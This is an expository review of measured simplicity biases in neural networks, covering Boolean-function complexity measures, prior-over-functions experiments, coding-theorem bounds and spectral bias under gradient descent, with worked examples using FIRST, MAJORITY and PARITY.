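# Simplicity biases of neural networks: what has been measured, and whether they favour the intended rule

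## What counts as a simple function, and why it matters on harder inputs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to compute simple functions more often than their number would suggest. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the formula reproduces a set of examples. For almost any set of examples, a vast number of different functions would fit equally well. These functions differ on other inputs, so what the trained network does with a new input depends on which of them it computes. Networks compute some kinds of these functions far more often than others.

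This matters in practice because people can reliably supply only examples whose answers they know. Labelling in specialised fields is slow and error-prone. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), people who hold a PhD or are studying for one can be wrong on as many as 40% of objective problems in fields such as physics. The same paper studies what it calls easy-to-hard generalization, meaning how well a model does on hard test problems after training only on easy ones, with difficulty defined by some human measure. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) looks at tasks so hard that human supervision may not exist at all. It distinguishes this setting from weak-to-strong generalization, where people can label the hard cases but may label them wrongly.

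Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could matter most when AI agents do research on the safety of later AI systems. Some of that research has no clear criteria of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. An agent could instead be trained on a related task that people can check, in the hope that the skill carries over. For example, it could be trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then used to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But nobody can measure whether the skill carried over without being able to judge the original task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions, which are better methods of judging the hard task or an understanding of generalisation good enough to predict the outcome. A theory of simplicity bias would be part of such an understanding.

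### What happens after training on easy problems

Language models have had mixed results in generalizing from easy problems to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reports that a model shown third-grade problems did almost as well on college problems as a model shown college problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) illustrates the easy-to-hard setting with the example of training on three-step plans and testing on five-step plans. In its experiments with Qwen models, training on easy instances improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate given answers). GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, did best.

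Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported a more discouraging result in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on it, using a statistical model from educational testing. They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten bins of rising difficulty, trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighbouring bins and less well as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which also failed in the planning experiments, so some of the conflict may come from the training method rather than from easy data itself.

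"Hard" can also mean different things for models and for people. Kordi and colleagues compared their ratings of difficulty for models with human measures of difficulty and found little agreement. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on a set of competition problems.

Accuracy scores like these also don't show which rule a model has learned. The intended rule is the general rule that the people who chose the examples had in mind. A shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the training examples but differs from it elsewhere. Telling them apart requires a setting where the alternatives can be written down, difficulty has a clear meaning, such as input length, and the right answer is always known. Functions of bits meet all three conditions, and most of the exact results on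 simplicity bias concern them.

### Functions of bits, and the networks that compute them

A Boolean function on n bits takes a string of n zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. Its truth table lists the outputs for all 2^n possible inputs in a fixed order. Each string of 2^n bits defines a different function, so there are 2^(2^n) functions on n bits. That is 256 functions for n = 3 and 2^128, about 3 × 10^38, for n = 7.

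A function that maps 7 bits to 0 or 1 has 128 possible inputs. Labelling 64 of them rules out nearly all such functions, but 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) still fit. On any unlabelled input, half of these return 1 and half return 0, so a learner that treats them all as equally likely has no reason to guess either value. To do better than chance on new inputs, a learner must favour some functions over others, and the true function must be among those it favours.

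Three functions are standard examples in this literature. FIRST returns the first bit of the input. MAJORITY returns 1 if more than half of the bits are 1. PARITY returns 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Some papers use "even" instead, which swaps PARITY's two outputs but doesn't change any of the measures below. All three functions are defined for every input length, so a researcher can train a network on short strings and test it on longer ones.

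The link between weights and functions is easier to see in a small network. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used one with seven input bits, two intermediate layers of 40 units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has about two thousand weights, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that it can express almost every function on seven bits. Before training, the weights are set to random values, which is called random initialization. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on the examples and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

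The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f before training. If every function on seven bits were equally likely, each P(f) would be 1 in 3 × 10^38. A network has a simplicity bias if simple functions have a much higher probability than that, but this claim is meaningful only after someone chooses a measure of simplicity.

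### Simplicity as a short description

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that outputs f's truth table. FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY can each be written in one line of code, even when n is large and the truth table has millions of bits. Most functions have no short program. Functions on seven bits have 2^128 possible truth tables, each 128 bits long, but there are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these tables can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. A learner that picked functions uniformly at random would therefore almost never pick a simple one.

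This measure depends on the programming language, which limits its use. Changing the language shifts K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That amount is negligible for long strings but can exceed the differences in K between 128-bit truth tables. Also, no program can compute K in general, since finding the shortest program would mean knowing which of the shorter candidates run forever without an answer. Finally, the definition assumes a universal machine, one that can run any program, whereas a network of fixed size is a map with weaker computational power. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) points out that such maps may be unable to produce some patterns with low K, or may have no efficient way of producing them.

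In experiments researchers replace K with something they can calculate, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each being the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A repetitive string yields few words. With the inputs in numerical order from 000 to 111, the truth tables on three bits break up as follows, with any leftover piece at the end counting as a word:

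- FIRST: 0 | 0001 | 111, three words
- MAJORITY: 0 | 001 | 011 | 1, four words
- PARITY: 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1, five words

Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading the string forwards and then backwards, take the mean of the two counts, and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant string scores only the logarithm. For a table of eight bits the logarithm is 3, and the backward counts here equal the forward ones, so the three functions score 9, 12 and 15. Eight bits are too few for this ranking to mean much, but the procedure is the same for 128 bits.

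The stand-in has known faults. It measures a string rather than the function itself, so the result depends on the order of the inputs. Shuffling the rows makes the regular table of FIRST irregular, although the function has not changed. Valle Pérez and colleagues use numerical order and judge the effect negligible for orderings that are themselves simple. Compression also misses regularities other than repetition. A short program can generate the digits of π, but standard compressors cannot shorten them, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) warns that such outputs can seem to violate a simplicity bias even though they are simple. Cruder substitutes do worse. Entropy, for example, depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones, so it gives the regular string 10101010 the highest possible score.

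### Simplicity as low sensitivity

The other family of measures is based on how a function's output responds to changes in its input, rather than on programs. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips of that input that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^n inputs.

With three-bit inputs, flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so PARITY has sensitivity 3 on every input and its average sensitivity is also 3. FIRST depends on only one bit, so its average sensitivity is 1. The sensitivity of MAJORITY varies with the input. It is 0 at 000 and 111, where no single flip changes the majority. It is 2 at each of the other six inputs, where flipping either of the two matching bits changes the majority. The average over all eight inputs is 12/8, or 1.5.

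The sensitivity profile keeps the information that averaging throws away: it records how many inputs have sensitivity 0, 1, 2 and so on. The profile of MAJORITY on three bits is 2, 0, 6, 0 and that of FIRST is 0, 8, 0, 0. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, build their analysis on the profile. By the average alone FIRST looks simpler than MAJORITY, yet FIRST has no input at which every flip is harmless, while MAJORITY has a great many once the strings are long. (A related count, block sensitivity, allows flips of whole groups of bits at once.)

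The average sensitivities of the three functions diverge as inputs get longer. On n bits, the average sensitivity of PARITY is n and that of FIRST is always 1. For MAJORITY it grows roughly as 0.8 times the square root of n, or about 2.2 at seven bits and 8 at a hundred. MAJORITY's sensitivity is much higher on inputs where the numbers of 0s and 1s are closest. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives its sensitivity on those inputs as n, but only flipping a bit that has the majority value can change the output. Kövér and colleagues give the correct maximum, which is n/2 rounded down, plus 1.

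If a function's truth table is filled in by coin tosses, flipping an input bit changes the output with probability one half, so the function's average sensitivity is near n/2. PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, about twice that of a random function, even though a one-line program can compute it.

### From sensitivity to degree

Average sensitivity has a second meaning, which ties it to the idea of frequency. To see it, write the bits as +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, for inputs and outputs alike. Every Boolean function is then a polynomial in which no variable appears squared, since the square of ±1 is always 1. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that this polynomial is unique. It is the Fourier-Walsh expansion of the function. FIRST is simply x₁, PARITY on three bits is x₁x₂x₃, and

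MAJORITY(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The formula correctly gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 when all three bits are +1, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when two are +1 and one is −1. Each coefficient measures how well the function matches the corresponding product of bits. MAJORITY agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on only two inputs, so that coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½.

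The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term of its expansion. FIRST has degree 1, while MAJORITY and PARITY both have degree 3. To tell those two apart, we can measure how much of each function is at each degree. For a function with outputs ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so each one gives its term's share of the function's total weight. MAJORITY has three squared coefficients of ¼ at degree 1 and one of ¼ at degree 3, so three quarters of its weight is at degree 1 and one quarter is at degree 3. All of PARITY's weight is at degree 3.

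Average sensitivity is the mean degree under these shares:

average sensitivity = sum over all terms of (number of bits in the term) × (coefficient squared).

For MAJORITY this is 1 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, which matches the hand count. The formula works because flipping bit i reverses the sign of exactly the terms that contain xᵢ, so the sum of those terms is half the difference between the outputs before and after the flip. The square of this sum is 1 where the flip changes the output and 0 where it does not, so its average over all inputs is the fraction of inputs at which bit i matters. The cross-products between different terms cancel in that average, leaving the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms containing xᵢ. Adding up these fractions for all n bits gives the average sensitivity, in which the squared coefficient of a term with k bits is counted k times, once for each bit.

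| Function on 3 bits | Truth table, 000 to 111 | Squared coefficients at degree 1, 2, 3 | Inputs with sensitivity 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 00001111 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 00010111 | 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 2, 0, 6, 0 | 1.5 |
| PARITY | 01101001 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 3 |

The link to frequency is a close analogy. A function of continuous inputs, such as an image's brightness at each point, can be split into waves, and the low-frequency waves vary slowly from place to place. Spectral bias is the tendency of training to fit the slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part. For functions of bits, products of bits replace waves and degree replaces frequency, because a product of many bits changes sign at almost every step from one input to its neighbours. Hahn and Rofin describe a bias towards low sensitivity as the counterpart,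 for sequences of symbols, of the spectral bias that others had found in other kinds of network.

### Which bias, from what cause, and towards which rule

The claim that networks favour simple functions combines several claims that can be true or false independently. One is about which simplicity bias networks have. PARITY is very simple by program length but maximally complex by average sensitivity, so evidence of a bias under one measure is not automatically evidence of a bias under the other.

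Another question is what causes the simplicity bias. The parameter-function map may already assign most weight settings to simple functions, in which case an untrained network with random weights would show the bias. Or the bias may come from the path gradient descent takes through those settings. Both could contribute, and experiments can separate them by comparing untrained networks with trained ones.

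A bias towards simple functions does not necessarily favour the intended rule, as an example with three-bit inputs shows. FIRST and MAJORITY give the same output on six of the eight inputs and differ only on 100 and 011. If the training examples are the six shared cases, four functions fit them, one for each way of filling in the two missing outputs. FIRST has the lowest average sensitivity of the four, at 1, MAJORITY has the highest, at 1.5, and the other two have 1.25. A learner that always chose the least sensitive function that fits would therefore choose FIRST. It would be right on both missing inputs if the intended rule was to copy the first bit, but wrong on both, despite a perfect training score, if the intended rule was to take the majority.

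## The view that architecture alone favours simple functions

Researchers can look for a simplicity bias without training a network. They set its weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. Because the procedure doesn't use gradient descent, any excess of simple functions must come from the parameter-function map and the distribution of the random weights.

A group at the University of Oxford, including Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chico Camargo, Ard Louis and Chris Mingard, argues that the excess is enormous and that it is the main reason networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new inputs. Others had already treated random networks as priors over functions, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces that idea to earlier work on Bayesian networks and infinite-width networks. The Oxford group added a claim about which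 functions the prior favours and a general argument for it.

### What untrained networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for their seven-input network up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be negligible. In fact some functions came up again and again. Ranked from the most common downwards, their frequencies closely followed the formula

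P(r) = 1 / (r × ln N),

where r is a function's rank and N = 2^128 is the number of functions. Since ln N is about 89, the formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. It has no constants to adjust, which makes the fit impressive. Carried down to the rarest functions, it implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. But 10^10 draws reveal nothing rarer than about one in 10^10, so some thirty of those orders are extrapolation. The shape and spread of the weight distribution hardly affected the curve.

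The next step was to compare each function's probability with its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is lower when the truth table is more repetitive. For example, the four-bit function that copies its last input bit has the truth table 0101010101010101. Read forwards, it splits into three words, 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, where the long remainder counts as one word because it only repeats what came before. Read backwards, it also gives three. The complexity is the average of the two word counts times log₂ of the table's length, or 3 × log₂ 16 = 3 × 4 = 12. The irregular table 0010111010011100 has just as many 1s, but it splits into five words forwards (0 | 01 | 011 | 1010 | 011100) and six backwards, so its complexity is 5.5 × 4 = 22.

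For the seven-bit plot, Valle Pérez and colleagues used 10^8 draws and left out functions that appeared only once, since their true probability could be far lower than one in 10^8. Every function with high probability had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The pattern was similar when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean formula, or by two quantities related to sensitivity. Using a sensitivity-like measure of complexity, they also found a similar correlation in a four-layer convolutional network (a design for images) that labelled 1,000 photographs.

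They also trained the seven-input network on functions of varying complexity and compared it with an unbiased learner, which guesses on every input it has not seen. The network's error on new inputs rose with the complexity of the target function. On truly random functions it did no better than the unbiased learner, and sometimes worse. The network's bias therefore helps only if the functions people care about are simple too.

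The prior can also yield a guarantee about error. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes theorem, a kind of result that limits a learner's expected error ε on new inputs with a chosen confidence 1 − δ:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The theorem assumes a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f), and it doesn't establish whether gradient descent does so. For a convolutional network given 10,000 images of handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the theorem guaranteed an error of at most 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. That guarantee corresponds to a P(U) of around e^−1,400. This is far larger than e^−6,931, the probability of getting all 10,000 labels right by tossing coins, and a P(U) that small would give a guarantee no better than chance.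 On a harder set of photographs, the guarantee was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%.

### Why a common function must have a short program

The theoretical argument applies to far more than neural networks. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) adapted it from the coding theorem, a result about random programs.

1. List every possible setting of the weights, work out which function each setting produces, and count. This gives P(f) for every function. The computation would take absurdly long, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, and this program is short. It needs only a description of the network and the number of input bits.
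2. Lay the functions end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability.
3. Identify a function by the binary digits of a point inside its stretch. A long stretch needs few digits, because a rough position is enough. About log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 digits will do, so a function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs 11.
4. Add these digits to the program from step 1. Together they form a complete program for f, so K(f) cannot be greater than their combined length.

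If c stands for the length of everything except the digits that depend on P(f), then K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c. Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

A function with high probability must therefore have a short program. In practice, Dingle and colleagues replace K with an approximation such as Lempel-Ziv complexity and write the bound as 2^(−aK(f) + b). The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. To estimate a, they divide log₂ of the number of possible functions by the largest complexity among those functions.

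The argument assumes that the weights take a finite number of values, which is true on any computer. There must be many functions and far more weight settings than functions, so that some functions can have many settings. The map from weights to functions must be nonlinear, because a linear map produces each of its outputs equally often. It must also produce few outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which Lempel-Ziv complexity rates as complex.

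The most important condition is that the map itself must be simple compared with its outputs. Dingle and colleagues tested a map that fails this condition. It multiplies a 32-bit string by a 32 × 32 grid of random +1s and −1s and keeps only the signs of the results, which form another 32-bit string. This map was strongly biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for over half of the inputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones because they mostly reflected the grid's 1,024 random entries. When the grid had a simple repeating pattern instead, the simplicity bias appeared. Neural networks meet the condition when they have enough inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the length of a network's description grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits n, whereas the truth table of the function it computes has 2^n entries.

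Seven input bits may be too few, however, for the bound to be informative. In most languages, a program that simulates a neural network would be longer than the 128-bit truth table of a seven-bit function, so the constant c would be larger than any difference in K that the bound is supposed to explain. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that such constants are hard to control and that the bound's success in small systems is surprising. The seven-bit result therefore rests on the experiment rather than on the theorem.

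### What the bound leaves open

The bound does not prove that networks are biased. If every function on seven bits had the same probability, 2^−128, the bound would still hold, because no truth table needs a program much longer than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that if there is a bias, it must be towards simplicity. Some networks may have no bias. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) discuss settings with other activation functions, such as tanh, where the prior appears to be uniform.

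The bound also allows a simple function to be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives an example for the perceptron, a network with no intermediate layers that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. It compares two functions on seven bits, one that returns 1 only on 1000000 and 0100000, and another that returns 1 only on 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity, but the second is much less probable. The input 0111111 shares 1s with many other inputs, so its weighted sum tends to rise and fall with theirs, and a perceptron rarely outputs 1 on it without also outputting 1 on some of them.

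The same paper also gives a limit on the combined probability of such exceptions. Functions whose probability is at least 2^Δ times below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), apart from an unknown constant factor. For functions at least about a thousand times below the bound, that is roughly 1 in 500. A random draw will therefore usually produce a function near the bound, even if most functions lie far below it. This limit held approximately for the seven-input network of 2018. However, a particular function that someone wants a network to learn may still be one of the exceptions.

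Proving that some simple functions are common requires a different argument. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives one based on counting redundant weights. Suppose a function needs only one intermediate unit, as FIRST does, and the network has seven inputs, 40 intermediate units and one output, with no constant terms. The network computes the function whenever one unit has the right seven incoming weights and the right outgoing weight, and the other 39 units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 39 units can take any value, so only 47 of the 320 weights matter. If each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the function has a probability of at least 3^−47, or about 4 × 10^−23. This is about 10^16 times the probability it would have if all functions were equally likely.

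Simplicity here depends on how few units a function needs, so it is specific to networks. The guarantee weakens quickly as each weight is allowed more possible values, and at eight values it falls below 2^−128 and no longer shows any bias in this example. The guarantee is useful because it identifies a mechanism. A function that uses few units leaves the other weights free to vary, so many settings produce it.

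Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that networks may even approximate universal induction, a theoretical method of prediction that gives every computable pattern a probability based on its shortest programs. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. For any such method, one can build a sequence by computing the method's forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The method never learns this sequence, although a program that generates it needs little more than the method itself. A neural network is a computable method, so it must fail to learn some patterns with short programs.

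### Is it only a preference for near-constant functions?

A function that returns 0 on almost every input has a short description and a low average sensitivity, so a network that merely tended to give the same answer to every input would look biased towards simplicity under either measure. Mingard and colleagues studied this tendency using a function's entropy. If p is the share of inputs on which the function returns 1, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that returns 0 and 1 equally often.

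Their first theorem concerns a perceptron on n bits with no threshold term (a constant added to the weighted sum). If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of its size and of the other weights, then the number of inputs on which the perceptron returns 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The proof depends on the signs of the weights, which can be illustrated with two inputs. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2. If both are positive, the perceptron returns 1 on 01, 10 and 11. With weights −1 and 2 it returns 1 on 01 and 11, with 1 and −2 only on 10, and with −1 and −2 on nothing. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different number of 1s, from 0 to 3. Mingard and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of inputs and almost any weight sizes, with each sign pattern giving a different number of 1s.

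On seven bits, the function that always returns 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, since it is the only function with a count of zero. A perceptron can compute seven functions with a count of one, which share another 1/128. Far more functions share each count near the middle of the range, so each of them has a much lower probability on average.

A second theorem covers deeper networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. If the units have no threshold terms, or sufficiently variable ones, adding a layer of ReLU units, the kind used in the seven-input network, never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. With very many layers, almost every random network computes one of the two constant functions. Mingard and colleagues found one exception to the preference for low entropy. If the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold term gives opposite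 answers to opposite inputs, so it returns 1 on exactly half of all inputs. The preference reappears when the network has more layers.

This effect is large enough to account for much of the seven-bit evidence. A prior that picked the number of 1s uniformly from 0 to 127 and then placed them at random in the truth table would give the constant function a probability of 0.8%, close to the 1.1% in the ranking formula. There are about 2.4 × 10^37 tables with 64 ones, so each would be 37 orders of magnitude less likely. Probability would also fall as Lempel-Ziv complexity rose, because tables with few 1s compress well. But this prior doesn't favour regular patterns as such, and it would give FIRST the same probability as any irregular table with 64 ones.

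The same caution applies to an example in *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, a popular account by a member of the Oxford group. In that example, random networks labelled 100 images of digits as even or odd, and one labelling had a probability of about 5%, compared with 10^−30 if all labellings were equally likely. That labelling most likely gives every image the same answer.

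Comparing functions with the same number of 1s separates a preference for regularity from the effect of entropy. Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 random perceptrons on seven bits. Among the functions that return 1 on exactly half of the inputs, the seven most common were those that copy a single input bit. On five bits, a perceptron without a threshold term can compute 370 functions with equally many 0s and 1s. Copying a given bit is about three times as likely as the average of these when the weights come from a uniform distribution, and about ten times as likely when they come from a bell curve. The preference for regularity is therefore real, but small compared with the effect of entropy. Valle Pérez and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Even when every target function returned 1 on exactly half of the inputs, the error on new inputs rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv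 complexity.

### How many flips it takes to change the answer

Stronger evidence comes from networks with longer inputs. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, analysed random networks with very wide layers of ReLU units and proved two results about strings of n bits, for large n. The first concerns the smallest number of flips that changes a network's answer to a given string. On average this is at least

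√(n / (2π ln n)).

The second result is that when bits are flipped in a random order, the average number of flips before the answer changes grows at least in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3. For a truth table filled in by coin tosses, the average is one flip for the first result and two for the second, however long the string.

De Palma and colleagues give an informal explanation. The network computes a number, then converts it to a 0 or a 1 depending on its sign. Flipping one of the n input bits changes that number by roughly 1/√n of its typical size. Random flips partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so it takes about n of them to move the number past zero. Always flipping the bit that moves the number furthest towards zero avoids the cancellation and takes only about √(n / ln n) flips.

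The first bound grows slowly, from 1.9 flips for 100 bits to 4.3 for 784 bits and 13 for 10,000 bits. For seven bits it is below one, so it adds nothing to the earlier experiments. Simulations of networks with two intermediate layers matched the predicted growth for inputs of about 100 bits or more.

The formulas behind the theorems also give the average sensitivity of these networks. Without threshold terms, flipping one random input bit changes the output with probability about 0.64/√n, so the average sensitivity is about 0.64√n. This is slightly less than the 0.8√n of MAJORITY and far less than the n/2 of a random truth table.

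Near-constant functions cannot explain this result. For two intermediate layers, the formulas imply that the share of strings on which a network returns 1 is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100% across networks. If truth tables had the same spread of shares but their 1s were placed at random, only about 2% of 100-bit strings would keep their answer no matter which single bit was flipped. De Palma and colleagues simulated networks with 100-bit inputs and found that about 62% of strings did. The networks therefore give similar strings the same answer far more often than a preference for one answer over the other would produce.

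This preference is narrower than a preference for short programs. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing PARITY shrinks exponentially as the number of input bits grows, even though a one-line program can compute it.

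## The view that training favours low frequencies

A rival account attributes the simplicity bias to training, which fits the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. On this view, the trained network stays simple because little error is left to correct by the time it could become complicated. Two groups independently reported this order in mid-2018. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) named it spectral bias, and *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018) called it the frequency principle.

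### The order in which networks fit waves

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1. The waves had 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles, each shifted by a random amount. They trained the network on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they split its output into component frequencies and compared each one with the same frequency in the target, averaging the results over ten runs.

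When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted them in order from slowest to fastest. In a second version of the experiment, the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest. The network still fitted the slow waves first, whereas a learner that removed the largest errors first would have started with the fastest.

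Xu, Zhang and Xiao found the same order in networks with one to tens of layers and tens to thousands of units per layer, using two activation functions and three training algorithms. Not all step-by-step numerical methods follow this order. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) solved the same differential equation with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, a standard technique that improves a solution in repeated steps. The network got the low frequencies right first, whereas the Jacobi method started with the high ones.

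Splitting a function into waves is impractical when its input is an image with hundreds of pixels. The 2019 paper instead averages the labels of similar images, weighting some more than others. It treats this average as the slowly varying part of the target and the remainder as the rapidly varying part. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, including the large image network VGG16, the error on the slowly varying part fell much faster than the error on the rapidly varying part.

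Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits as noise. A slow wave worsened the network's best score on held-out images, because the network fitted the wave along with the digits. With a fast wave, the best score barely changed. The error on held-out images dipped early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the noise, and then rose.

### How the order affects new inputs

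A network trained for long enough fits every frequency present in its training data, but the order in which it learns them helps determine its values between the training points, where the data leave the function undetermined. If the inputs are 1/200 apart, a wave with 5 cycles and a wave with 205 cycles have identical values at all of them. A network that learns slow waves first will fit the data with the 5-cycle wave, leaving no error that would make it learn the 205-cycle wave. This is the right choice if the target varies slowly. Xu, Zhang and Xiao point out that the network will generalise badly if the target has a strong component too fast for the spacing of the data.

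The same reasoning explains why stopping training early often helps. In one of their experiments, a network learned a stepped sine curve from 300 noisy points. Its error on test points fell while it was fitting the curve and rose once it began to fit the noise.

The outcome also depends on the initial weights. Xu and colleagues trained the same network twice on a staircase-shaped function, with initial weights of typical size 0.1 and then 10. The initial function was nearly flat with the small weights and fluctuated wildly with the large ones. Both networks fitted the training points, but only the one with small initial weights was accurate between them. In the other, training had not removed the initial fluctuations between the points, where there was no training error to correct. So gradient descent yields a smooth function only if the random initial function is already smooth, which depends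 on the parameter-function map and the distribution of initial weights.

A preference for low frequencies is a disadvantage when the target is not smooth. The 2019 paper uses it to explain why networks generalise poorly on PARITY, whose weight is all at the highest degree, which corresponds to the highest frequency.

### The kernel explanation

For very wide networks, the order has a mathematical explanation, which Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025) set out roughly as follows in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*.

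1. Let uᵢ be the network's error on training input xᵢ, meaning its output f(xᵢ) minus the correct value. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is half the sum of the squared errors.
2. Let ∇f(xᵢ) be the list of numbers giving how strongly the output at xᵢ responds to each weight. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights θ at the rate dθ/dt = −Σⱼ uⱼ ∇f(xⱼ).
3. This change in the weights alters the output at every input. The error at xᵢ therefore changes at the rate duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ, where K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the product ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ).
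4. If K stays constant during training, the errors can be split into patterns that shrink independently of each other. Each pattern has its own rate λ, and after time t its size is e^(−λt) times what it was at the start.

K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large for two inputs when the same changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction, which usually means that the inputs are similar. The patterns in step 4 are the eigenvectors of the matrix of K values, and the rates are its eigenvalues.

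An example with two similar inputs shows why training fits slowly varying functions first. Suppose K is 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two. If the errors at the two inputs are equal, correcting one also reduces the other, and both shrink at the rate λ = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If the errors are equal in size but opposite in sign, each correction nearly undoes the other, and they shrink at the rate λ = 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. By time t = 5, equal errors have fallen to e^(−5), or 0.7%, of their initial size, while opposite errors are still at e^(−0.05), or 95%, and don't reach 0.7% until t = 500. A slowly varying function has similar values at neighbouring inputs, so errors in it shrink quickly, as the equal errors do, while errors in a rapidly varying function behave more like the opposite errors.

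Larger steps don't remove this difference in speed, because a step longer than 2 divided by the largest λ makes the fastest-shrinking pattern overshoot and grow. The number of steps needed to fit a pattern is therefore at least on the order of the largest λ divided by that pattern's λ, or 100 in this example.

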